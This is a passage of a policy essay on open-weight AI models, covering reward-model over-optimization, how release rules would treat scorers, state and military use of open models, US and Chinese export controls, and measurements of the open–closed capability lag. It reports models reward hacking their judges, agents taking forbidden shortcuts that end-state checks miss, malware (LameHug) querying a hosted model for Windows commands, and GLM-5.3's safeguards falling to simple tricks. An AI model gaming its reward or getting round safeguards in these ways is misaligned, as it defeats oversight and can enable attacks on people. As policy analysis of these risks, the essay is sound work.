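Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers differ from what the original model would write, and *α* and *β* depend on the scorer. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models trained on more data reached a higher peak, while those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance.

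AI judges have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once with the closed GPT-4o-mini as its judge and once with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and the closed judge did worse. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were unanimously rejected by the closed panel. With GPT-4o-mini, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the other kept improving.

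Even the stronger judge couldn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Judges given the list preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate and less relevant. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that changing the reward during training reduces this kind of reward hacking.

Most automatic checks on agents cover only the end result, so they can miss misconduct along the way. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secrets. A check on the final state would reward an agent even if it opened all of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned agents that "repaired" old code by looking up later versions of the same project.

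Over-optimization therefore slows anyone who trains with scores, but it puts open developers at a disadvantage only to the extent that open scorers are worse. A low compute cap might make them worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which fits under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on only 62% of medical criteria, mostly because it gave credit for things that weren't there. But gpt-oss-20b, about a sixth the size of gpt-oss-120b, reached 90%, so a good judge needn't be very large.

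### Would a release rule cover a scorer?

None of the laws and plans described so far appears to have a category for scorers, so everything depends on how rules for models in general apply to them. Take Skywork's reward model made from Qwen3-8B. If each of its 26 million pairs runs to 2,000 tokens, one pass through them takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

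which is a quarter of the amount that triggers monitoring under MIRI's draft. Adding the pre-training of Qwen3-8B, on 36 trillion tokens, brings the total to about 1.7 × 10^24. The same file is either negligible or too big for an open tier capped at 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the rule counts inherited compute.

The European definition of a general-purpose model also gives an odd result, because it depends on whether a model can generate language. An ordinary reward model outputs a single number, so it seems to fall outside the definition however large its base model is. Nvidia's reward models write out their reasoning first, so they are more likely to fall inside it.

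A reward model outputs only a number, but it isn't narrow like a protein model, because most of the network is still a language model. Gao and colleagues made theirs by adding a score output to a GPT-3 model. Someone could probably restore the text output with some retraining. Nobody would bother with Skywork's reward models, since the Qwen3 and Llama models they were built from are already public. But if a company published a reward model made from an unreleased base model, it would in effect be publishing most of that base model. A regulator should treat a reward model as a copy of the model it started from. An AI judge needs no rule of its own, since it is a general model with a list of criteria in its prompt.

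A compute cap on released models also doesn't restrict private scorers. Nemotron 3 Nano uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so even 36 trillion tokens of pre-training would take only 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, the Qwen model that became its scorer took about 4.8 × 10^24. A developer could keep such a scorer private and legally publish the small model trained with it. Scoring transfers less information than distillation, though. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so the verdicts on 1.2 million attempts would fit in 150 kilobytes. They can make a model more likely to do things it already does sometimes, but they can't teach it many new facts.

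Ordinary software tests are the hardest thing to restrict. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes an environment for training agents to use Atlassian's workplace software that takes only a few hundred lines of Python, including the checks. SWE-bench Verified relies on tests that programmers wrote to catch their own mistakes. A trainer can produce rewards by running ten thousand times the same test file that a programmer runs before a release, so a general restriction would affect all software development. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by banning research into better post-training instead of restricting the tests.

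A government could more plausibly restrict environments for one dangerous skill, such as breaking into company networks. But public security competitions supply puzzles with checkable answers, and OpenAI needed only 264 of them for its hacking experiment with gpt-oss.

### Who needs open scorers

People who defend open scorers reply that safety researchers use the same tools, which is true. Prime Intellect used its environments both to train INTELLECT-3 and to test it against other models, and the studies of over-optimization above required researchers to train models against scorers and observe the failures. *Signed RL Environments* notes that rewarding shortcuts teaches a model to take them, which gives outsiders a good reason to inspect the environments that developers use. However, an employee of one environment company told Barber and Denain that customers ask for training environments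 perhaps 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks. An exemption for evaluation, though easy to write, would also be easy to abuse.

Large developers would lose little if the public tools disappeared. They already build many environments in-house, partly to keep their priorities confidential, and can buy the rest. Universities and smaller companies, including those that study how scoring fails, would bear the loss. Someone who wants the open tier to fall behind would see slowing the smaller companies as the purpose of the rule, though losing the outside research would still be a drawback.

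Such a rule wouldn't have to reach every programmer with a test suite, because a few companies like Nvidia and Prime Intellect publish much of the best material. Everything they have already released would stay in circulation even if they were persuaded to stop, but old environments lose value as models improve. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, and somebody then has to write a harder one.

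## Rival states' use of open-weight models

A foreign army can download the same models and training tools as a university. The security form of the leakage objection is that every open release therefore also helps rival states. Their soldiers and spies get a capable model without building one, and their AI companies get a better starting point for the next frontier model. Evidence that the soldiers and spies benefit doesn't establish that the companies do. An officer who uses a model to sort intelligence reports gains something even if his country never trains a better one, while a company near the frontier gains only if the release lets it do something it couldn't already do.

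### Papers, tenders and attacks

The best-known military case is ChatBIT, a model built to answer military questions. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers, some of them from the main research academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 13B on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. In their paper, the researchers compared ChatBIT favourably with other models, but they didn't explain how they measured performance or say whether it had been put into service. Meta's licence prohibited military use.

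The work was cheap. If each record ran to 500 tokens, one pass through them took

$$6 \times (1.3 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{7}) \approx 3.9 \times 10^{18}\ \text{FLOP}$$

or a little over two hours on a single H100. Llama 2 13B itself took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so it would have qualified for an open tier capped at 10^24. A two-tier rule of that kind would not have prevented the case that critics of open release cite most. The paper proves that military researchers wanted to adapt a Western model and could do it. It is very weak evidence that the PLA gained a useful weapon.

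Later records mostly mention Chinese models. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers. That October, Reuters reviewed PLA tenders from that year and found about a dozen that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The official's count included suppliers' records, which may explain why it was higher. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes two more records, which two House committees found. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the committees have also reported attacks that used open models.

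| Case | Open model | Stage it reached |
|---|---|---|
| P60 military vehicle, February 2025 | DeepSeek | The state arms maker Norinco unveiled it |
| LameHug malware, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hackers used it against Ukrainian government bodies |
| PLA cyber training facility, July 2026 | DeepSeek | The PLA invited bids |
| Military project on a network cut off from the internet | Models from four Chinese developers | The military specified them in a procurement record |
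| Breaches of South Korean banks, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek | An attacker used it |

A tender shows what a buyer wants, not whether a supplier delivered it or soldiers rely on it. The offline project does show one reason armies like having the weights, since a model that runs only on its developer's servers can't be used on an isolated network. But a Chinese developer could install a private copy for the PLA without publishing anything, so these records are weak evidence of the effect of *open* release.

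LameHug is the best evidence that a hostile state has used an open model in a real operation. The Ukrainian team attributed it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. The malware sent requests to a copy of Alibaba's model on Hugging Face, received Windows commands in reply, and ran them to collect documents. The hackers were using a Chinese model on an American company's servers, without having to download it. Hugging Face could have cut them off, but they could then have switched to their own copy. The task was simple enough that a much smaller model could probably have done it.

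According to public accounts that the House Homeland Security Committee cites, the attacker in South Korea ran a DeepSeek model inside an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security. The attack on banks did real damage, but it is not by itself evidence about a foreign army's use of such models.

States use closed models as well. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of Gemini among the government-backed hackers it had identified. Google could at least watch what they did and close their accounts.

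### Who builds on whose models

Chinese developers borrowed from Meta at first, but mostly its model designs. DeepSeek's first language model closely followed Llama's architecture, and so did Yi, a 2023 model from the Beijing company 01.AI, but both companies trained their own weights from scratch. Meta had described the architecture in papers and published the code, so withholding the weights alone would have changed little. When Chinese developers reused Llama's weights, as DeepSeek did for two of its small distilled models, the results were well behind their best work. The more serious accusations since then concern distillation from closed American models.

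Open weights are more valuable to countries with weaker AI companies. T-Bank, a Russian bank under American sanctions, built its T-Pro models by training Qwen further on Russian text. This is a civilian project, but it shows that organisations save the most from a release when they can afford post-training but not the pre-training of a comparable model.

By 2026 American companies were, in turn, making heavy use of Chinese models. Airbnb told the House committees that customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship Composer 2 on a base model from Moonshot. According to IANS, the public learned this only because an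 independent developer recognised the base model.

*Two Loops* (2026), from USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, describes Qwen as the largest model family on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Lawfare reports that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. The 61% figure probably overstates their market share, because many businesses buy Claude or GPT directly from the developer rather than through OpenRouter.

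If open releases help rival developers, China is now the main source of that help. The American company Anysphere benefited from the Chinese developer Moonshot's pre-training without paying for it, and American laboratories can study everything Moonshot publishes. An American who argues that open weights help rival countries' companies has to explain why this help doesn't count, or accept that the current arrangement partly favours the United States.

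The reversal became obvious with Kimi K3. In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire calls it the best open-weight model. The House committees wrote in November that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cyber abilities. They cite a Zhipu model that rivalled Mythos Preview after five months. That lag is hardly shorter than six months, but it no longer provides safety because, according to the committees, a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

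### Washington keeps deciding not to ban them

American officials have looked for a way to restrict Chinese open models since at least 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists four ideas from that year:

1. The Commerce Department would put several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.
2. Security agencies would publish a warning about the laboratories, to discourage American companies from using their models.
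3. An executive order would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
4. The Commerce Department would use its powers over domestic supply chains against the models.

Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four ideas. Some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared, and the ideas came back. The White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating sanctions and trade bans before the administration backed off for the time being, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In July, the administration settled on defending open models in general while accusing Moonshot of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

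The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but later that year Prime Intellect, an American company, built INTELLECT-3 on Zhipu's published weights. This suggests that listing a laboratory does not cut off American access to its models, although a source told Axios that it would in effect do so. The list mainly restricts what others may supply *to* a company, so it does little to stop people downloading weights the company has already published.

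The only American control placed on a model in 2026 applied to a closed one. In early June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, then lifted the restrictions by early July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, saw an opening for cheaper Chinese models in particular. Foreign customers who have just lost access to an American service have good reason to prefer open weights, because nobody can cut off their access to a model they have already downloaded.

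The August framework for reviewing models before release leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework's text also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their developers release them. The framework also depends on companies wanting the government's good opinion, which Moonshot has little reason to seek.

Congress has focused on who may *use* Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying models made by "foreign entities of concern" or software built on them. CTB and Zhou Zhou point out that an American company could lose its federal customers because of the base model in its product. The House committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose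 an "AI bill of materials" so that buyers can see what a product contains, which is easy to defend after Composer 2.

These measures address the risk that a Chinese model behaves badly inside an American system. The security objection starts with a different worry, and none of the measures would take a model away from the PLA or Russian hackers.

### Beijing's draft export controls

In July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping gave a speech encouraging open source and calling for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

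Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking only the first half of that speech seriously. The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so it presumably found the risks of Kimi K3 and its predecessors acceptable. The benefits are that foreign businesses build on Chinese technology, start-ups attract investors and staff, and companies short of chips don't have to serve every user themselves. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might change the government's judgment. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because China's controls on its own internet are strong and a top model can need millions of dollars of hardware.

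On 16 October the Commerce and Science ministries published a draft revision of China's export control catalogue. It adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents it as routine and aimed at no particular country. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw a potential shift away from Beijing's long embrace of open weights in his October essay *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

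So far, China mostly allows open models to be released abroad. Its draft export controls cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but exempt access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and that the controls wouldn't apply to technology already in the public domain. An account affiliated with state television called the licences for open releases automatic. On 22 October the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

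A Chinese company could face a full licence application to install a controlled model on one foreign customer's servers, but a simpler procedure to release the same weights to everybody. The American AI Diffusion Rule had the same oddity because it exempted open weights. Export law developed to control secrets, and both governments have found it awkward to apply to something a company intends to give away.

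The draft includes a narrow closed tier. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence, core government work and critical information infrastructure. Companies could not export this technology. The ban depends on a model's data and purpose and doesn't mention size, so a very powerful commercial model could still fall outside it.

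| Date in 2026 | Government | Measure | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | United States | Export controls on Anthropic's latest models, since lifted | None |
| August | United States | Voluntary review before release | Leaves them out |
| October | United States | Bills against federal use of Chinese models | Would limit buyers, not publication |
| 16 October | China | Draft export catalogue | Registration of some transfers now, easier licences for open releases |
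| 16 November | United States | Limits on remote use of advanced chips | None directly |

The consultation on Beijing's draft rules closed on 15 November. Exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules are issued. Registration may matter more than the licences because it gives officials advance notice of a release and a convenient opportunity to object.

### A state that trains its own models

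For China, the procurement records support Amodei's answer that open weights matter little to a government that can train its own models. The PLA asks for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, and it would have access to them even if the public did not. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* describes how Beijing encourages its armed forces to work closely with civilian companies. ChatBIT was built when Llama was a more attractive starting point than it is now.

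His answer doesn't cover Russia, Iran or any other state that can't train a model near the frontier. For them an open release can be a large gift, but it matters who else is giving. Let *A* be the ability of the best American open model at some military task, and *C* the ability of the best Chinese one. An American release adds

$$\max(A, C) - C$$

to what such a state can get for nothing. While *C* is larger than *A*, this is zero, and an American ban on open weights would deny Russia nothing. Ability isn't really one number, of course. An American model might be the best one that fits on a drone or a laptop even while Kimi K3 leads overall, and then its release would add something.

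The formula also shows why Beijing's draft matters to Washington. If China kept its strongest models at home, *C* would stay at the level of the last release, and American open models would soon be the best available. An American restriction would then deny rivals capability they could not get from other open models. Each government's restriction is worth more if the other restricts too. This is an argument for an agreement, but also a reason for either to hesitate before going first. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne, so they have somewhere to discuss an agreement.

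### Allied armies want them too

Defenders of open release reply that friendly forces benefit too. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* suggests that a varied supply of open models could help the Pentagon by letting it choose between suppliers, run models securely on its own systems, and adapt them to unusual tasks. CSIS calls these reasons preliminary. Days after the ChatBIT story, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, despite its general ban on military use.

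Most of these benefits require access to a model's weights, which a developer can provide without publishing them. A defence ministry can sign a contract for a private copy, as the PLA could with DeepSeek. Public release does more for a small contractor that can't negotiate such a deal, or an ally that would rather not ask Washington for permission each time. The military case for open models is therefore strongest for users like these, and a rule that closed only the largest models would preserve some of the benefit to them.

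### What influence a free model buys

The argument that seems to have persuaded the White House is about influence: if American companies stop publishing strong models, the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. The industry letter from Microsoft (2026) makes the point in general terms, arguing that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not on a single frontier model.

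Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telephone networks that Chinese companies built abroad twenty years ago. Ethiopia came to depend on its network and needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain some bargaining power. Some Chinese writers say openly that they want a similar result. The House committees cite researchers at a state academy who describe pairing cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Cheung and Wang cite a law professor who sets out the conditions attached to open models offered as a "digital public good" for poorer countries.

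The committees' evidence makes the comparison with telephone networks seem weak. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid them nothing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months, but said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. A downloaded model also keeps working if relations worsen, while a closed service may stop working, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June. OpenRouter traffic and download counts measure popularity, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) sensibly urges policymakers to find out how people use these models before acting.

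Influence could still grow when a developer releases its next version. A business that has built its tools around Qwen will want the newer Qwen, and the developer can then charge for it or attach conditions. The committees report that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A business that depends on Qwen can switch only if another developer publishes a comparable model. An American rule that closed the upper tier would remove most of the likely alternatives among large models, but American developers could still compete for users whose work a small model can do.

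## Whether frontier-scale compute still limits who leads

The main reply to the leakage objection is that anyone can download Kimi K3, but very few of those who do could train its successor. Published weights, methods and training tools spread freely, but only a few companies can afford the chips needed to build the next frontier model. Alexander and Amodei both rely on this when they say that open models will remain behind.

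### What developers use chips for

Compute thresholds are based on the compute used to train the finished model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates this at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, both closed models from the summer of 2025. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 came out about six months later and used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 148 on Epoch's general capability index, against 150 for GPT-5 and 147 for Grok 4. GPT-5 used 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 used 86 times as much. The comparison with GPT-5 is fairer because Epoch suspects that xAI's models are inefficient for their size.

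Researchers have to test whether a promising idea still works in larger models. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI developers spend most of their compute budget on such tests rather than on final training runs.

Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of chips. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, from August 2026, is a good example of what post-training can add. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), says every gain came from more post-training.

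Finally, someone has to pay to run the agents. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. A thousand such runs would cost $46,000, which a criminal group could afford.

Owning the hardware is harder. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. If each parameter takes half a byte, one copy fills 1,400 gigabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s. That is more than the 16 chips MIRI's draft would leave unregistered. Running many thousands of agents on AI research takes a data centre.

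So a newcomer who downloads a model gets the result of all the training and experiments that went into it, but not the chips needed to run it at large scale or to do the experiments needed to develop the next one.

### Living with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI asked whether developers in the two Chinese companies' position could make up the difference by using their chips more efficiently. Efficiency helps them catch up only if they gain more from it than the leaders do. A method that doubles what everyone can do with a chip leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged.

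Developers with little compute could try to invent better methods, but Epoch thinks compute-rich companies probably innovate faster. It notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The leaders can test more ideas, and can test them at full size. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice what DeepSeek's do, even after adjusting for living costs. Scarcity does push developers towards risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several, including GRPO.

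Copying an advance is easier than making it first. In 2021 a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Their model scored about 80 on a standard accuracy measure, compared with 90 for the original. Several companies also had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a copier still has to find out which details matter and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying evidently hasn't spared them the cost of research.

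Epoch thinks distillation does the most to help other developers catch up with the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to copy. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a compute-poor developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, and by much more for a narrow skill. A several-fold reduction would narrow a tenfold compute gap but not close it.

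This analysis is convincing about who leads, although Epoch admits that its evidence is thin. It is less reassuring about which developers will release open weights, because an open developer need not be short of chips. Most happen to be Chinese companies with limited hardware, but if a company with frontier-scale compute published its best model, the frontier lag would fall to zero that day. Meta came close to making this its policy in 2024 before it backed away.

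Epoch expected the gap between American and Chinese developers to hold or widen over the next two or three years, partly because of export controls on chips. A company with more chips can also use more copies of its best model for its own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### Thirty-six cheap ideas

If developing new methods required frontier-scale compute, a shortage of chips would also limit the knowledge that open developers build on. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests whether it does. The paper lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and, for each one, adds up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it. It also records how powerful the researchers' hardware was.

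| Innovation | What it does | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Basic design of nearly all language models | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.1 |
| RMSNorm, 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a model's parameters and the other values needed to update them among many chips, to save memory | Negligible | 50 |
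| FlashAttention, 2022 | Computes the same result with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 |

The last column converts Barnett's figures at about 1,000 trillion operations a second per H100. A cluster of 16 H100s, running as efficiently as MIRI's calculation assumes, would get through all the experiments in the transformer paper in about 42 minutes:

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{19}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 2{,}500\ \text{seconds}$$

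Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed with limited compute. Limiting each project to the compute that trained GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half, as would limiting it to eight H100s. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training compute because they do the same mathematics faster and can be checked with a short test. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

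Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may outnumber the successful ones. Counting them probably wouldn't make the caps effective. If the transformer had taken twenty failed projects of the same size, the total would still be under a tenth of the 10^22 FLOP that triggers monitoring in MIRI's draft. The totals also leave out the later work of showing that an idea holds up in a large model, which is a more serious omission because it often takes far more compute than the original paper. Barnett also excluded post-training and anything that closed developers kept secret.

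The trend also disadvantages small laboratories. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about a thousand H100s. A cap at that level might then slow progress, although Barnett notes that researchers short of chips would look for ideas that need fewer of them.

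Barnett's result weakens the version of the reply in which open developers make no progress because they lack the compute for research. A university can still come up with something as important as FlashAttention. But the companies with the most chips can read the same papers, and they gain the most from any method whose advantage grows with scale. Innovation that needs little compute therefore makes the open tier more capable without giving it a way to overtake the leaders. It also explains why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips.

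### Training over the internet

People without a large data centre could pool chips at many sites. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips exchange updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. DiLoCo, a method from 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. Barnett warns that progress in distributed training could seriously undermine limits on large training runs.

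Prime Intellect used such a method in 2024 for INTELLECT-1, then the largest model that anyone had publicly reported training across scattered sites. It had 10 billion parameters and learned from about a trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{12} = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took almost 100 times as much compute and GPT-5 about 1,100 times as much. The technique has had two years to improve since then, but it would have to grow enormously before a group of volunteers could challenge OpenAI.

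Inspectors have more reason to worry about distributed training than OpenAI does. INTELLECT-1 used six times the compute that triggers monitoring under MIRI's draft, without a single large site that inspectors could find. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute, because most of the machines only generate attempts, send back text and scores, and occasionally download updated weights.

### Measuring the lag

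If compute holds open developers back, they should trail by a fairly steady margin, and on broad tests they do. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the closed leader had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months. It rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, so a good part of the disagreement between published lags comes from how they define catching up. An earlier Epoch AI calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months.

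The gap between open and closed models has been less steady on another general index, the Artificial Analysis index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb matched each record-setting open model to the first closed model with the same score. The gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months by mid-2026. Raschka's figure of 93 days for early December falls within that range.

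Epoch gives two reasons why such numbers may make open models look better than they are relative to closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their strongest models, and unreleased models can't be included in the comparison.

Lags on particular skills are mostly longer. On AISI's 70 short hacking tasks, which covered individual skills such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network that required a chain of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test it kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell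 whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed. The institute didn't try hard to get the best out of the open models, and its test networks had no defenders.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also examined GLM-5.2. Two other estimates for hacking come from a Lyptus Research study, reported by The Decoder, and from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which combines several benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

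| What the test covers | Source | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| General ability | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| General ability | CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 |
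| Hacking, short tasks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| Hacking, long attacks | AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Nearly 7 |
| Hacking, task length | The Decoder | Open models in early 2026 | 5.7 |
| Hacking, combined index | Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 6 to 7 |

These figures are inconsistent on whether the lag is growing or shrinking, and most of the differences between them are no larger than those between methods. For planning, it seems reasonable to assume a lag of about half a year, and a longer one for long tasks.

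### MIRI's two-year forecast

In March 2024 MIRI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by roughly two years. It had compared GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March 2022, with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model of similar ability released in December 2023. MIRI called the inference naive, and a single pair of models is weak evidence.

The lag turned out to be less than half as long as MIRI had forecast. Claude 3 Opus was among the strongest closed models when MIRI wrote, and by that December the open model DeepSeek-V3 had matched it on the Artificial Analysis index. Two years after the forecast, open models were far beyond that level. Withers (2024), a researcher at the think tank CNAS, also misjudged the direction, writing in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag.

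MIRI wanted caution about open release even though it expected two years' warning. There has been much less warning than that, so its mistake doesn't help its opponents.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Epoch AI, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its lag figures whether open models would reproduce such a jump.

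Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company held back the weights for two weeks of further testing because it thought the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis published at the end of September, likened the model to Mythos Preview. In its simulations, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

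Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An open model had apparently matched Mythos Preview's jump in under five months, counting to the release of its weights.

Other evidence is less favorable to GLM-5.3. If Barry's lag of six to seven months is counted from the model's August release, it puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Zhipu's own results, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, vary by skill. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding vulnerabilities, just above the 83.8% of Mythos 5, Anthropic's later model, but only 54.4% at turning them into attacks, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three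 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making the release of GLM-5.3 look reckless. But CAISI had already called it the most capable open model for hacking, and Irregular's result supports that assessment. Most likely, GLM-5.3 can build individual attacks about as well as Mythos Preview but is less dependable over a whole operation.

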